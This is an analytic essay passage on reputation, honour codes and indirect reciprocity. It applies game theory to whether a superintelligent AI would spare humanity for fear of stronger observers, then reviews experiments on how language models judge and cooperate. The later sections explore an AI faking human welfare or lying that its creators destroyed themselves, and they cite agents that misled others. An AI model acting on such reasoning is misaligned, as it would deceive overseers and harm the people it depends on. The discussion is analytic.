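Women and children did become safer in this period. Gillingham (2012), in *Surrender in Medieval Europe*, explains that warriors had routinely killed the men and regarded capturing and enslaving women and children as a respectable aim of war. Once slavery declined, people began to see women and children as non-combatants. On this account, warriors accepted a rule against harming the weak after losing a major reason to capture them. This fits the earlier point that reputation protects the weak best when hurting them brings little benefit.

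### Who could challenge a gentleman?

Duelling gave gentlemen a reason to be careful about insulting one another, because an insult could lead to a challenge and refusing one looked cowardly. The National Endowment for the Humanities describes 27 rules that a group of Anglo-Irish gentlemen drew up at Clonmel in 1777, partly to decide which offences a man could settle with an apology. *The Code of Honor*, an 1838 manual by a former governor of South Carolina, has separate chapters on each party's duties before the fight and on the duelling ground.

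Duelling rules applied only among equals. The Library of Congress (2016) explains that a challenge to a duel confirmed that the challenger regarded his opponent as a gentleman. He would probably have attacked a man he did not consider a gentleman with a whip or a cane instead.

A servant could not use the duelling code against a gentleman. Regency History's *Duels* notes that a gentleman could refuse a challenge without harming his reputation if the challenger was unworthy in rank, such as a servant, or in character, such as a known criminal. In the earlier models, justified defection let a donor refuse to help someone who had behaved badly. The duelling code also excused a gentleman for refusing someone solely because of their rank.

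The observers were other gentlemen, who judged a man by whether he stood up to his equals, so insulting a servant risked neither his life nor his reputation. Ladies had more protection, because the Clonmel rules treated an insult to a lady as serious enough to require a duel. But the rule didn't protect her maid, and the lady herself presumably needed a gentleman to fight for her.

### How did slaveholders judge one another?

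The historians Bertram Wyatt-Brown and, to some extent, Kenneth Greenberg thought that honour drove much of the behaviour of white people in the American South before the Civil War. Wyatt-Brown's *Southern Honor* (1982) describes a society preoccupied with rank and deference, in which a man of honour was supposed to do all he could for his community.

Not everyone belonged to that community. Wyatt-Brown wrote that honour required white Southerners to reject "the lowly, the alien, and the shamed", who belonged "outside the circle of honor". The passage appears in an obituary on the Wade Hampton Camp's website. American Heritage quotes a contemporary complaint that slaveholders' sons were taught it was manly to hit their nurse in the face.

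Slaves had a part in the honour system, but their opinion of a master couldn't harm him. Wyatt-Brown argued that honour required slaves to show sincere respect for all white people. A reviewer of his book objected in Southern Changes that slaves typically only pretended, to survive. Masters who forced slaves to look respectful couldn't tell from their behaviour what the slaves really thought.

*Chivalric Slave Masters* (Fox-Genovese and Genovese, 2005), however, quotes slaveholders who thought that honour required kindness. James Holcombe told Virginia's agricultural society in 1858 that being a gentleman meant being a kind master, and believed that public opinion would prevent cruelty. David Outlaw, a congressman from North Carolina, wrote that he couldn't bring himself to sell most of his slaves because he felt partly responsible for their welfare.

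These statements show what some slaveholders wanted to believe about themselves, or wanted others to believe. During the war, thousands of slaves whom their masters had thought loyal fled to the Union side and described horrific treatment. The masters could hardly believe it, which suggests that they or their neighbours had paid little attention to how slaves were treated.

William Harper, a South Carolina judge, made a more selfish argument. He wanted the public to condemn cruel masters harshly because their cruelty gave outsiders a reason to hate slavery, which endangered every other slaveholder.

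Suppose there are 100 slaveholders, and one of them gains 2 units by being cruel. Outsiders then think worse of all 100, and each loses 0.1. The cruel master is still 1.9 better off, but the other 99 lose 9.9 between them. If his good standing is worth 4 to him, and the others withdraw it when he is cruel, he will do better to stop.

Strong agents can therefore have a selfish reason to discipline one another for mistreating the weak, even if none of them cares about the mistreatment itself. But this requires outsiders who judge them as a group and whose opinion matters to them. Concern for that opinion also gives them as much reason to hide cruelty as to prevent it, and no reason to object to cruelty that outsiders accept. Harper wanted to protect slavery. He also wrote that public opinion *should* restrain cruel masters "if possible", which suggests it didn't already do so reliably.

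### Did honour help to end foot-binding and slavery?

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah makes the best-known case that honour can bring moral progress. In an interview with Big Think, he defines honour as a right to respect under some code. His book *The Honor Code* (2010) examines the end of duelling in Britain, of foot-binding in China and of the Atlantic slave trade. He doesn't deny that honour has done harm. The Kojo Nnamdi Show's *Honor and Moral Revolutions* (2010) introduced his argument by noting that people have used honour to justify foot-binding and the killing of rape victims by their own families.

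According to Hamilton College's *Appiah Addresses Changing Codes of Honor in Levitt Lecture*, Appiah argues that all three practices long survived moral and logical arguments against them, and ended when people came to see them as dishonourable.

The end of duelling comes closest to an elite changing its own rule. According to Kirkus Reviews' summary of Appiah's account, growing democracy in the nineteenth century made public opinion less sympathetic to duels, and the custom died when a few men who weren't aristocrats took it up. Gentlemen no longer gained distinction from something that shopkeepers did. The change saved gentlemen's lives but did little for the people below them, and it depended partly on the gentlemen's wish not to resemble those people.

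Foot-binding lasted for centuries in China, then disappeared within a few decades around 1900. The Princeton Alumni Weekly reports Appiah's view that this happened once China began to worry about its reputation among other nations. Chinese leaders made the decision, but with a foreign audience in mind. The girls whose feet were bound included their own daughters, so this was partly a change in how the elite treated its own members.

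In Britain, working people helped to change what counted as honourable. According to Kirkus Reviews, few Britons denied that slavery was degrading, but abolition succeeded only when a majority agreed that slavery stained the nation's honour. Many workers who supported abolition were intensely racist. They opposed slavery because they took pride in their own labour, and nothing dishonoured labour more. This gave them a stake in how slaveholders treated people whom they may not have cared about. The observers in the earlier models had no such stake. The workers' stake depended on the labour they had in common with the slaves, so they could not have had the same reason to defend a pigeon or a permanently disabled person.

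According to a review on the Carnegie Council's website, honour doesn't have to be hierarchical, and an honour code can in principle treat everyone as equal in dignity. Such a code could protect even people who can't contribute, much as they can have honorary good standing in the Mutual Aid Game. But people would first have to adopt the code. The changes in China and Britain came about with the help of foreigners and workers, who had power or wealth that the elite couldn't ignore.

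The Independent's *The Honour Code*, a review of Appiah's book, argues that shifts in power between nations and classes were the real cause of the revolutions Appiah describes. This explanation is compatible with Appiah's, because a change in power can make an elite care about the opinion of people it used to ignore. In the reviewer's account, China had once been a world of its own that needed neither the respect nor the ideas of other countries. Its rulers began to care about foreign disapproval of foot-binding only when China had become a declining member of a wider community of nations and needed both.

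## Does the prospect of meeting someone stronger give a reason to treat the weak well?

Like China's rulers, an agent that can safely ignore everyone else today might not always be able to. In *On Master and Slave*, his 47th letter to his friend Lucilius, the Roman philosopher Seneca gave advice that suits this position: "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your betters."

He expected some readers to reply that they had no master. He answered that they were still young and might yet have one. Queen Hecuba of Troy and King Croesus of Lydia had become captives, and some well-born Romans had become shepherds.

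Seneca also tells the story of Callistus, a slave whose master put him up for sale. Callistus later became powerful, and the same master stood in line at his door and was turned away. This is direct reciprocity, since Callistus himself shut out the man who had sold him. It gives people a reason to be kind only to those who might become powerful themselves, which excludes animals such as pigeons.

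Hecuba's case is closer to indirect reciprocity, because strangers captured her. But Seneca doesn't claim that her captors asked how she had treated her own slaves. If they didn't ask, her past kindness couldn't have helped her. His advice gives a selfish reason for kindness only if the stronger agent considers how the weaker one treated those below it, and treats it accordingly.

### A chain of civilisations

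Imagine a series of civilisations, each stronger than the one before. Each discovers the civilisation below it, and the one above may later discover it. The stronger one decides how to treat the weaker, which cannot retaliate. If it is kind, both get a payoff of 2. If it is selfish, it gets 3 and the weaker one gets 0. Kindness raises the weaker side's payoff by 2 and lowers the stronger side's by 1, as in a donation game with *b* = 2 and *c* = 1.

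The game has two equilibria. In one, every civilisation is selfish. Nobody rewards a good record, so a civilisation that was kind would give up 1 and get nothing back. In the other, each civilisation treats the one below it the way that civilisation treated the next one down. The weakest civilisation has no record because there is nobody below it, so the rule must add that the second-weakest should be kind to it anyway. This is the same sort of special provision as honorary good standing in the Mutual Aid Game.

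| Position in the chain | Payoff if everyone is selfish | Payoff if everyone is kind |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 0 | 2 |
| In between | 3 | 4 |
| Strongest | 3 | 2 |

Every civilisation except the strongest does better if all are kind.

### How likely does the stronger agent have to be?

Let *p* be the chance that a stronger civilisation arrives, knows the record and follows the rule. A kind civilisation gets 2 now and expects 2*p* later. A selfish one gets 3 now and nothing later from a civilisation that follows the rule. Kindness is the better choice if

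2 + 2*p* > 3,

so *p* has to exceed 1/2. This is the old condition *q* > *c*/*b* with a more demanding probability on the left, because it's no longer enough that someone knows the record.

Suppose a civilisation is 90% sure that a stronger one will arrive, 80% sure that the newcomer will know its record, and 60% sure that a newcomer who knows it will follow the rule. Each of these is more likely than not, but *p* is only 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.43. Kindness is then worth about 2.86, compared with 3 for selfishness. Even if the stronger civilisation were certain to arrive, *p* would rise only to 0.48.

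Newcomers who would be kind to anyone don't help meet the condition, because they would be just as kind to a selfish civilisation. Delay makes the condition harder to meet. If the encounter is far enough in the future that a civilisation values its outcome at 80% of the same payoff today, *p* has to exceed 62.5%.

Agents may not settle on the kinder equilibrium even though nearly all of them prefer it. People who make this argument often expect that once enough agents adopt the rule, others will do better by joining them. With the first two probabilities above, however, a newcomer loses by following the rule unless more than 69% of stronger civilisations follow it. The civilisations also meet one at a time, so they can't agree to switch together. The strongest civilisation gets 3 under universal selfishness and only 2 under universal kindness, so it would lose by imposing kindness on the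 others, even if it were able to.

### What happens at the top?

An agent that is sure nobody stronger exists has a *p* of zero and no reason of this kind to be gentle with anyone. Its certainty also affects the agents below it. Suppose everyone knows that the chain has exactly ten civilisations. The tenth will be selfish, because nobody will judge it. The ninth can foresee this, so it has nothing to gain from a good record and will be selfish too. The same reasoning applies to each civilisation from the eighth down to the second.

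This can happen even if no civilisation is certain of being the strongest. Suppose everyone agrees that the chance of meeting someone stronger falls by ten percentage points with each step up the chain, from 90% to 80% to 70% and so on. The civilisation with a 40% chance will be selfish whatever the one below it did. The one below, with a 50% chance, can foresee this and has no reason to be kind either. The same reasoning applies at each step down to the civilisation with a 90% chance.

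The kind equilibrium can survive if the chance of meeting someone stronger looks the same from every position in the chain. This can happen when a civilisation can't tell whether it is third or thirtieth, and those below it can't tell either. The argument therefore requires an agent to be unsure whether something stronger exists, and to expect that any stronger agent it meets will be similarly unsure.

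### Who would punish a selfish civilisation?

The rule that each civilisation should copy the one below it also has a flaw, because a self-interested civilisation would sometimes do better by breaking it. Suppose a civilisation discovers one that was selfish, and that *p* is 0.8. If it follows the rule and is selfish in turn, it gets 3 now and nothing later, because the next civilisation will copy its selfishness. If it spares the offender, it gets 2 now and an expected 1.6 later, for a total of 3.6.

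Offerman, Potters and Verbon (1998), in *Cooperation in An Overlapping Generations Experiment*, point out that copying is a Nash equilibrium in a very similar game, because nobody gains by being the first to stop if everyone has been kind so far. But the equilibrium depends on a threat that agents would be foolish to carry out. Image scoring is unstable for the same reason.

There are at least two ways to repair the rule. Under a "grim trigger", a civilisation is kind only if every civilisation before it was kind. This makes the threat believable, because after one selfish act nobody expects kindness again and there is no good record left to protect, but it also means that a single selfish civilisation ends kindness for good. The other way is justified defection again, which Offerman and colleagues call the "defector-detector" principle. Under this principle, a civilisation is selfish towards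 the selfish, but not towards those who were only punishing them.

The choice between these versions matters to humans because they are already part of the chain, with power over chickens and a poor record of treating them. Under a grim trigger, that record would mean stronger agents had no duty to be kind to humans or anyone else. Under the defector-detector rule, an AI could exploit humans and keep its own record clean. Simple copying is the only version in which later observers would judge the AI by its own conduct alone. The AI would then have a reason to spare humans whatever they had done to chickens, but simple copying is the version that isn't coherent.

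Like other rules that allow justified defection, the defector-detector rule rewards an AI for finding fault with humans. Seneca saw the same habit in kings, who "insist that they have received injuries, in order that they may inflict them."

### How much of the past does a newcomer have to know?

Like the standing rules, a grim trigger and the defector-detector rule require a newcomer to know about earlier acts as well as the last one, possibly back to the start of the chain.

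Economists have studied this problem in chains of human generations, where the young support the old and hope that the next generation will do the same for them. Bhaskar (1998), in *Informational Constraints and the Overlapping Generations Model*, finds that even mild limits on what people know about the past can make such support impossible to sustain unless people choose partly at random. In theory, random choice works even among people who know little. But if each person's preferences also vary slightly in unpredictable ways, the only possible outcome is that nobody gives anything.

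Bhaskar's working paper *Sustaining Inter-Generational Altruism When Social Memory Is Bounded* reaches a similar result for people who can see the actions of only a fixed number of predecessors. Suppose, for example, that each civilisation can learn about only the last three acts. The tenth knows what the seventh, eighth and ninth did, while the eleventh will know what the eighth, ninth and tenth did. The eleventh can't react to what the seventh did, so the tenth has no reason to let that act influence its own choice. Every civilisation therefore ignores the oldest act it knows about, so only two acts affect its choice. The same reasoning then reduces two to one and one to none, at which point nobody reacts to the past and kindness earns nothing.

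Public labels avoid this problem by summing up an agent's history. But somebody has to update the labels and pass them on, and it's hard to see who would do that for civilisations that meet once in a hundred million years. If nobody does, the 0.8 in the 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 example has to be the chance of knowing the whole history of the chain, and 80% seems too high for that.

### What did students do in a chain like this?

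Offerman and colleagues had students at Tilburg University play a game for money in which each player chose once, in turn. A kind choice lowered the player's own earnings and raised the previous player's. Each player earned 50 guilders if everyone was kind and 30 if everyone was selfish. A selfish player with a kind successor earned 70, and a kind player with a selfish successor earned 15. After each choice there was a 90% chance that another player would follow, so nobody knew who would be last. In the main version, players could see every earlier choice before making their own.

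Only 5 of 31 choices were kind. The researchers then ran the game with a second set of students, who received advice from an earlier participant to follow a grim trigger strategy and an explanation of why it would be in everyone's interest. This time 11 of 30 choices were kind. The increase could have been due to chance, though that is fairly unlikely.

The students who received the advice did respond to one another's records. They chose kindly 60% of the time after a kind choice and 29% of the time after a selfish one. But kind choices still earned less, an average of 36 guilders compared with 42.50 for selfish ones. To close that gap, successors would have had to reward kindness nearly 80% of the time.

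The students also wrote down complete strategies for the game. Of the 38 who had received the advice, 16 planned to be selfish whatever had happened before. When the researchers combined the group's strategies at random on a computer, the share of kind choices started at 37% and fell to 7% further along the chain. Without the advice, it stayed at about 18%. The advice made kind choices less common in the long run because students who followed the grim trigger stopped being kind as soon as they came after someone selfish.

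Fourteen students wrote their own strategies for rewarding or punishing earlier players. Ten of them planned to be selfish if they were second in line, even though the first player had made no choice and so had done nothing wrong. This is especially discouraging for the weak, because these students were willing to reward a good record but not to give the benefit of the doubt to someone who had never had the chance to earn one.

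By this count, slightly more than half of the students who received the advice took earlier choices into account in some way. The journal version, *Cooperation in an Overlapping Generations Experiment* (2001), however, reports that most participants ignored history even with the advice. An earlier experiment, *Transfers and reciprocity in overlapping generations experiments* (1995), found fairly high levels of giving between generations. But giving depended little on whether later players could see who had given, so people probably gave for reasons other than reputation.

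A superintelligent AI would understand the game better than a student playing it for the first time. It would still have to estimate how many stronger agents would act selfishly regardless of another agent's record, because understanding the game doesn't reveal that number.

### Would an AI preserve humanity as a precaution?

Similar reasoning underlies the argument that a superintelligent AI might preserve humanity in case observers turn up later. Some versions rely on distant AIs that reason alike and never make contact. Those versions don't involve reputation, because nobody learns what the AI did.

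The argument draws on the "grabby aliens" model of the economist Robin Hanson and his colleagues. In this model, advanced civilisations expand quickly through space, but they are so rare and recent that their light hasn't reached Earth. If humanity appeared early in the history of the universe, other civilisations are likely to appear later, perhaps within hundreds of millions of years. The model depends on disputed assumptions, including that civilisations tend to expand and that humans are typical observers, but the argument only requires that the AI can't rule the model out.

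Even a small chance of being judged may be enough reason for an AI to preserve humanity, because the stakes could differ greatly from those in the chain game. Suppose that preserving humanity takes 0.1% of the AI's resources, and that a stronger civilisation would leave the AI alone if it had preserved its creators but take everything if it hadn't. Preserving them is then worthwhile if *p*, the probability that such a civilisation will judge the AI, exceeds 0.1%, rather than the 50% required in the chain game. On these assumptions, the AI should preserve humanity even if it thinks there is a 99% chance that nobody will ever judge it.

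The share of resources would not be this small at first, however. When the AI has only Earth, leaving it to humans means giving up nearly everything or accepting a slower start. The argument's author concedes that sparing humans could also be dangerous. They might build a second AI with different goals, or side with a rival civilisation when one arrived.

With probabilities this low, the AI would also have to consider observers with the opposite preference. A stronger civilisation might prefer to deal with ruthless agents, or the operators of a simulation might be selecting for them. If the AI sees a 0.5% chance that preserving humanity will save it and a 0.45% chance that doing so will ruin it, the difference is 0.05%, which is too little to justify giving up 0.1%. The author replies that an AI unsure which kind of observer to expect should avoid doing anything irreversible. That is a good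 reason to wait if the AI expects to learn more. But the AI might think that detailed records of human biology and culture would keep its options open even if it kept no humans alive.

Most stronger civilisations might not care how an AI treats humans. The author compares humans to honeybees, which people have found useful without giving them a say. States do sometimes object to how other states treat animals, as Australia does to Japanese whaling, but these complaints are a small part of their relations. If stronger civilisations took about as much interest in humans as states take in animals, an AI that treated humans badly could expect a complaint at worst.

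### Could a later observer tell what had happened?

The author considers verification one of the weaker parts of the argument. A visiting civilisation might find billions of smiling humans and be unable to tell whether they were happy or whether the AI had forced them to smile. If faking their welfare takes fewer resources than providing it, a selfish AI will fake it. Visitors who expect this will give no credit for smiling humans, and the AI will then have no reason even to fake their happiness. The author replies that an AI that really had looked after its creators would want others to check. It could welcome inspectors and build records designed to last.

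A visitor could more easily notice that an AI's creators were missing altogether, since something must have built it. But the AI could claim that they had destroyed themselves. The claim would be plausible, because the author thinks humans might do that before any AI can reason about distant observers. A visitor that accepted the excuse would treat a guilty AI the same as an innocent one.

If AIs could inspect one another's minds, they might not need records of past conduct. The author doubts that two AIs would allow this without knowing which was stronger or more deceptive. An advantage of preserved humans is that a visitor can look at them without the AI revealing how it works.

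### How well would the AI have to treat people?

The argument is meant to show that humans might survive, and its author accepts that they might do so in misery. An AI could keep a small population alive at bare subsistence, without political rights or advanced technology. Some people would consider a long future like that worse than extinction.

How well an AI would treat humans depends on what stronger observers demand. If they only check whether the AI's creators are still alive, the AI has no reason to do more than keep them alive. Doing only that would also be weak evidence of good character, as when a philanthropist gives away a tiny fraction of a fortune for the sake of appearances. Much more generous treatment would be stronger evidence.

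Seneca's advice suggests a higher standard, on which a stronger civilisation would treat the AI as well as the AI had treated humans. An AI that kept humans in a zoo could then expect to be kept in one. But under this standard, a small sacrifice no longer protects everything the AI has, which was what made the precaution attractive. Suppose the stronger civilisation lets the AI keep the same share of its resources that it had left to humans. An AI that left humans 0.1% would have given that up for nothing if nobody stronger ever arrived, and would save only about the same amount if someone did. The sacrifice would therefore be worthwhile only if the odds of meeting such a civilisation were better than even, as in the chain game.

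## How do today's AI models judge those who help and those who refuse?

The stronger observers discussed in the previous section may never appear, but some AI systems can already judge conduct, and researchers have begun to test which assessment rules these systems use. Most of the tests involve large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, asked 21 language models to act as observers. Each prompt introduced two people and told the model that it already had a good or bad opinion of one of them, the recipient. The other person, the donor, then helped or refused to help, and the model had to call the donor "good" or "bad". The researchers varied the names, the wording and the type of help to produce 43,200 prompts, split equally among the four combinations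 of helping or refusing a good or bad recipient. All the models date from before mid-2025.

Twenty of the 21 models usually approved of donors who helped good recipients and disapproved of donors who refused. The exception was Llama 2 7B, a small early model, which approved of 85% of these refusals.

The models disagreed about how to judge donors when the recipient was bad. Most fell between image scoring and simple standing, because they nearly always approved of helping a bad recipient but varied in how often they excused refusing to help one. The table shows how often some models called the donor good.

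| Model | Donor helps a bad recipient | Donor refuses a bad recipient | Donor's gain from helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 96% | 14% | +0.82 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 31% | +0.69 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 46% | 1% | +0.45 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 62% | +0.38 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 69% | +0.31 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62% | 70% | −0.08 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27% | 83% | −0.56 |

If good standing is worth 4 and helping lowers the donor's payoff by 1, a selfish donor will help whenever the gain in the last column exceeds 0.25. For bad recipients, the gain exceeds 0.25 in 15 of the 21 models. A strong agent with observers like these would have a reason to help a weak agent, even one labeled bad because of its failures.

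Those 15 models also share the flaw of image scoring, since donors do better to help defectors too.

Newer and larger models were usually more willing to excuse refusals. GPT-3.5 Turbo approved of 31% of refusals to help a recipient labeled bad, while GPT-4o approved of 69%. DeepSeek's V3 approved of 30% and its R1 approved of 68%. If this trend continued, helping a weak agent with a bad label would earn the helper less and less standing.

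The figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet needs some caution because the model often declined to answer, especially when the donor had refused to help, and the averages leave those replies out. In one of them, it wrote that it couldn't call someone good or bad on such limited information. The Japanese participants who rated justified defection as neutral may have had a similar reservation, but their rating scale let them express it.

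The models' verdicts also depended on details of the situation. Some prompts described a concrete need, such as money for food, and compared what the donor would give up with what the recipient would gain. Models were almost 40% less likely to excuse refusing a bad recipient in these prompts than in prompts with a vague request for help. This is mildly encouraging for the weak, who often have urgent needs, but the prompts differed in several ways at once, so the need itself may not have made the difference. Changing the gender or apparent origin of the names shifted the verdicts by up to almost 10%.

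### What would these verdicts do to cooperation?

Pires and colleagues also simulated populations in which everyone adopted a model's verdicts. Each population had 100 agents, who could help everyone, nobody or only those in good standing, and who tended to copy whichever strategy was earning most. Help gave the recipient five times what the helper gave up. Agents occasionally made mistakes.

When reputations were public, donors helped in about 96% of encounters under stern judging, 75% under simple standing, 51% under image scoring and 24% under shunning. Most of the language models produced rates between 50% and 75%. Only Llama 3.3 70B, whose verdicts resembled stern judging, came close to the maximum. GPT-4o's rate was lower than its verdicts on bad recipients would suggest, because it also excused a fifth of refusals to help good ones.

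The ranking of the rules reversed when agents formed private opinions. Llama 3.3 70B's rule, the best of those tested when reputations were public, then produced almost no cooperation, much as in the earlier example where Dan misread what happened on the stairs. Rules close to image scoring, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku's, kept cooperation at a moderate level in both cases.

So AIs that kept their own opinions of one another might cooperate best under a rule that also rewards helping the weak. But the simulations fix the assessment rule in advance, so they don't show that AIs would adopt this one.

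### How easily can a prompt change the rule?

Pires and colleagues repeated the test with four models, adding one of four instructions to the prompts. The most consistent effect came from telling the model that its opinion could affect whether people helped others in future, and that the goal was to maximise cooperation. All four models then moved towards image scoring, although stern judging would have served that goal better with public reputations.

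This instruction changed what a selfish donor should do. Without it, Gemini 1.5 Pro's verdicts made helping a bad recipient slightly worse for a donor's standing than refusing, a difference of −0.08. The instruction raised that difference to +0.43, which is worth 1.7 to a donor who gives up 1 to help.

Other instructions had erratic effects. When the researchers asked models to imagine themselves in the donor's place, Phi-4 approved of 84% of refusals to help a bad recipient, up from 53%, but Qwen 2.5 7B approved of fewer. When they asked what would happen if everyone judged as the model did, Llama 3.1 8B condemned almost everybody, and its approval of donors who helped a good recipient fell from 85% to 2%.

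### What if one member of a group is bad?

In the earlier models, a donor faces one recipient at a time. In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) study groups of three, in which each player can contribute 1 to a common pool. The pool is multiplied by a fixed factor and split equally among all three players, including any who contributed nothing.

If the factor is 2 and all three pay, each makes a profit of 1. If one player pays nothing, the pool is worth 4, so the two contributors make 0.33 each and the freeloader makes 1.33. Players can't exclude the freeloader from the pool, so they can only deny it a profit by withholding their own payments.

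Wei and colleagues checked all 262,144 combinations of an assessment rule and an action rule for this game. When the factor was only 1.1, which leaves little to gain from cooperating, 128 combinations still kept cooperation stable. All 128 follow a principle the paper calls "all good, help; one bad, halt". Players contribute if both of the others are good. If exactly one is bad, a good player may withhold its contribution without losing standing.

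The study doesn't include players who can't pay, but the same arithmetic shows how this principle would affect them. Suppose one of the three is weak and has a bad label because it never pays. The two able players then stop contributing, and everybody gets nothing. If observers treat the weak player as good instead, the able players each make 0.33 and the weak one gets 1.33. The able players therefore benefit from excusing it when the factor is 2, but they would lose money by contributing if the factor were below 1.5.

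Under 12 of the 128 combinations, a whole population can also get stuck with bad reputations. The strictest of these let a bad player recover only by contributing alongside two good ones. If only a tenth of the population is good, that opportunity comes up in about one game in a hundred, so the number of good players keeps falling. If most players are good at the start, the same rules keep cooperation high. Wei and colleagues suggest giving people a fair second chance and limiting false accusations. A second chance would help a weak agent only if the agent could earn it without contributing.

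### How did GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judge group members?

Between September and December 2025, Wei and colleagues tested whether two more recent language models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, follow this principle. Each prompt described the game and the players' reputations, then asked whether one player's action was acceptable. The researchers called the actions X and Y so that words like "cooperate" wouldn't influence the answer, and repeated every question 50 times.

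Both models roughly followed image scoring. They tended to approve of players who contributed and disapprove of those who didn't, whatever the reputations of the other players.

The researchers then added background theory to the prompt. One version summarised what the leading eight have in common. Another asked for judgements that would sustain cooperation and deter freeloading, and explained that withholding help from someone with a bad reputation could be acceptable. Both versions made the models less willing to approve of helping bad players and more willing to approve of refusing them, especially when both of the other players were bad. When only one was bad, the models still excused a refusal in only a minority of cases.

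Both versions of the prompt stated that refusing to help a bad player could be right, so the change mostly shows that the models adopt a rule when someone describes it. In the earlier tests, an instruction to maximise cooperation that didn't mention justified refusals moved models the other way, towards image scoring.

Wei and colleagues consider the models too forgiving to protect a group from exploitation. But this leniency gives others a reason to help a weak agent with a bad label. An AI that learned more of the theory might protect cooperation better while giving others less reason to help such an agent.

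### What do AI agents do when they also have to act?

In the tests so far, models judged other people's choices and had nothing to gain or lose. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had language models play the donation game against one another and told them to maximise their own long-term payoff. No two agents met twice, and each donor became a recipient in the next round. In one version, recipients could post a public message, in one of five tones, about how the donor had treated them.

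Without these messages, six of the eight models tested never helped anyone when the game had no fixed end. GPT-4o mini helped 36% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 8%. With the messages, the rates rose to between 60% and 100%. DeepSeek's V3.1 always helped when it used its reasoning mode, in which it works through a problem at length before answering.

The reasoning models helped when it benefited them. When the game had a known last round, which should in theory remove the incentive to cooperate, they mostly refused despite the messages, while some of the simpler chat models kept helping. The reasoning models also helped more when future payoffs were weighted more heavily. In their notes, agents that cooperated explained that a good reputation would bring them help later. Agents that reason like this would presumably stop helping the weak if they noticed that nobody gave them credit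 for it.

In a robustness test that bears directly on the weak, the researchers added an agent that never helped and never posted a message. The other agents criticised it and gradually stopped helping it, which is how a reputation system should handle a freeloader. But an agent that was unable to help or post would have behaved the same way.

The design also relies on recipients to report how donors treated them. A pigeon can't do that, so someone else would have to see how it was treated and think it worth reporting.

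When the researchers replaced the messages with a bare 1 or 0 and didn't tell the agents which meant good, cooperation dropped sharply. For several models, telling them which was which restored only some of the cooperation. A convention for judging how others treat the weak might similarly need some explanation.

### Can an agent learn what observers want?

In *The Reciprocity Gradient*, Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks instead of using language models. Their agent had to learn from experience how to behave in a population that already had its own ways of judging. This is difficult because the reward for a good deed arrives late and through other people, as Ana's van did.

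The agent first watches the others and models how each of them acts and judges. It then uses these models to calculate how a small change in its own behaviour would spread through everyone's opinions and eventually affect its payoff, and adjusts its behaviour accordingly. It also learns what to report about others, since its reports influence whom the others help.

In the main test, the agent reached about 99% of the payoff from full cooperation. Two standard learning methods ended up helping almost nobody because they learned from the immediate loss of helping but not from the distant reward.

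When each pair of agents met only once, any reward had to come through indirect reciprocity, and the figure fell to 79%. The agent still chose whom to help based on their reputations, but its reports about donors no longer depended on what the donors had done. Lin and colleagues attribute this to a much weaker learning signal, because the agent's reports had less effect on its own later payoffs.

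The result suggests a problem with relying on self-interested observers. Donors can learn to satisfy whatever rule the observers apply, including one that rewards kindness to the weak, but observers may never learn to judge carefully if they gain little from it. They gain especially little from judging how others treat the weak.

Learning to manage a reputation does not make an agent kind either. In another of their experiments, the agent played a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The agent learned to exploit partners in good standing when it played against two opponents that used stern judging.

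### Do language models trust a good record?

Language models don't always respond to reputation as the theory predicts. *CoopEval* (2026) tested ways to sustain cooperation and found that reputation worked much less well than letting the same agents meet repeatedly. Giving models more information about a partner's past made cooperation slightly less likely.

Models also cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the last round than with partners who had no history. This would help a weak agent without a record, and it contrasts with the behavior of the Tilburg students who denied the first player the benefit of the doubt. But if agents with good records get less help than strangers, no agent has a reason to earn a good record by helping the weak.

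de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, found a more conventional pattern. Models played 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with a scripted partner, after learning whether a questionnaire had shown the partner to be cooperative or competitive. Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o cooperated about 58% of the time with partners who had a good reputation and 33% with those who had a bad one. The partner's actual behaviour mattered more.

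The same study tested later reasoning models, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2. They relied more on the partner's reputation and behaviour, and less on its facial expressions. Some cooperated until the end, while others consistently defected in the last round, when their partner could no longer respond. A weak agent can't respond in any round, but the study tested how models treat a partner who can reciprocate, so it doesn't show how they would judge someone else's treatment of a partner who can't.

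### Has anyone tested recipients who cannot help?

None of the experiments by Pires, Wei, Zhu, Lin and their colleagues includes a recipient who is unable to help. In Pires's and Wei's experiments, a recipient with a bad label has earned the observer's disapproval in some unspecified way. In Zhu's and Lin's, every agent takes a turn as donor, so each has a chance to help. A model that excuses refusing a recipient with a bad label might not excuse refusing someone who never had a chance to earn a good one.

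The observers in these experiments aren't much stronger than the people they judge, either. Zhu's and Lin's agents are equals who depend on one another's help. Pires and Wei put the model outside the game, where it doesn't depend on the players, but don't tell it that it has power over them.

The closest work on unequal power may be *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), which studies cooperation among language-model agents with different amounts of authority. In its case studies, agents exploited their greater power or misled others about the facts. The paper leaves open whether other strong agents would think worse of them for it.

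A simple first test would be to add to the prompts of Pires and colleagues a sentence saying that the recipient has never been able to help anyone and never will be. If models then called 95% of helpers good and 40% of refusers good, the gain from helping would be 0.55, enough for a selfish donor with the usual payoffs to help. A second version could say that the model is far stronger than both people and will never need anything from them.

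### Would a model act on its own verdict?

Even a clear answer to such a prompt would be weak evidence of how an AI would treat a helper, because the model gives up nothing by calling someone good but might have to give something up to help them. A judgment matters to a donor only if the observer later acts on it, by helping those it called good and refusing those it called bad.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, measured how often small language models act against their own judgement. Claude and GPT models wrote 248 situations for the test, each in two versions. In one version, a person faced a choice and the tested model had to say which option was right. In the other, the model was in that person's place and had to choose.

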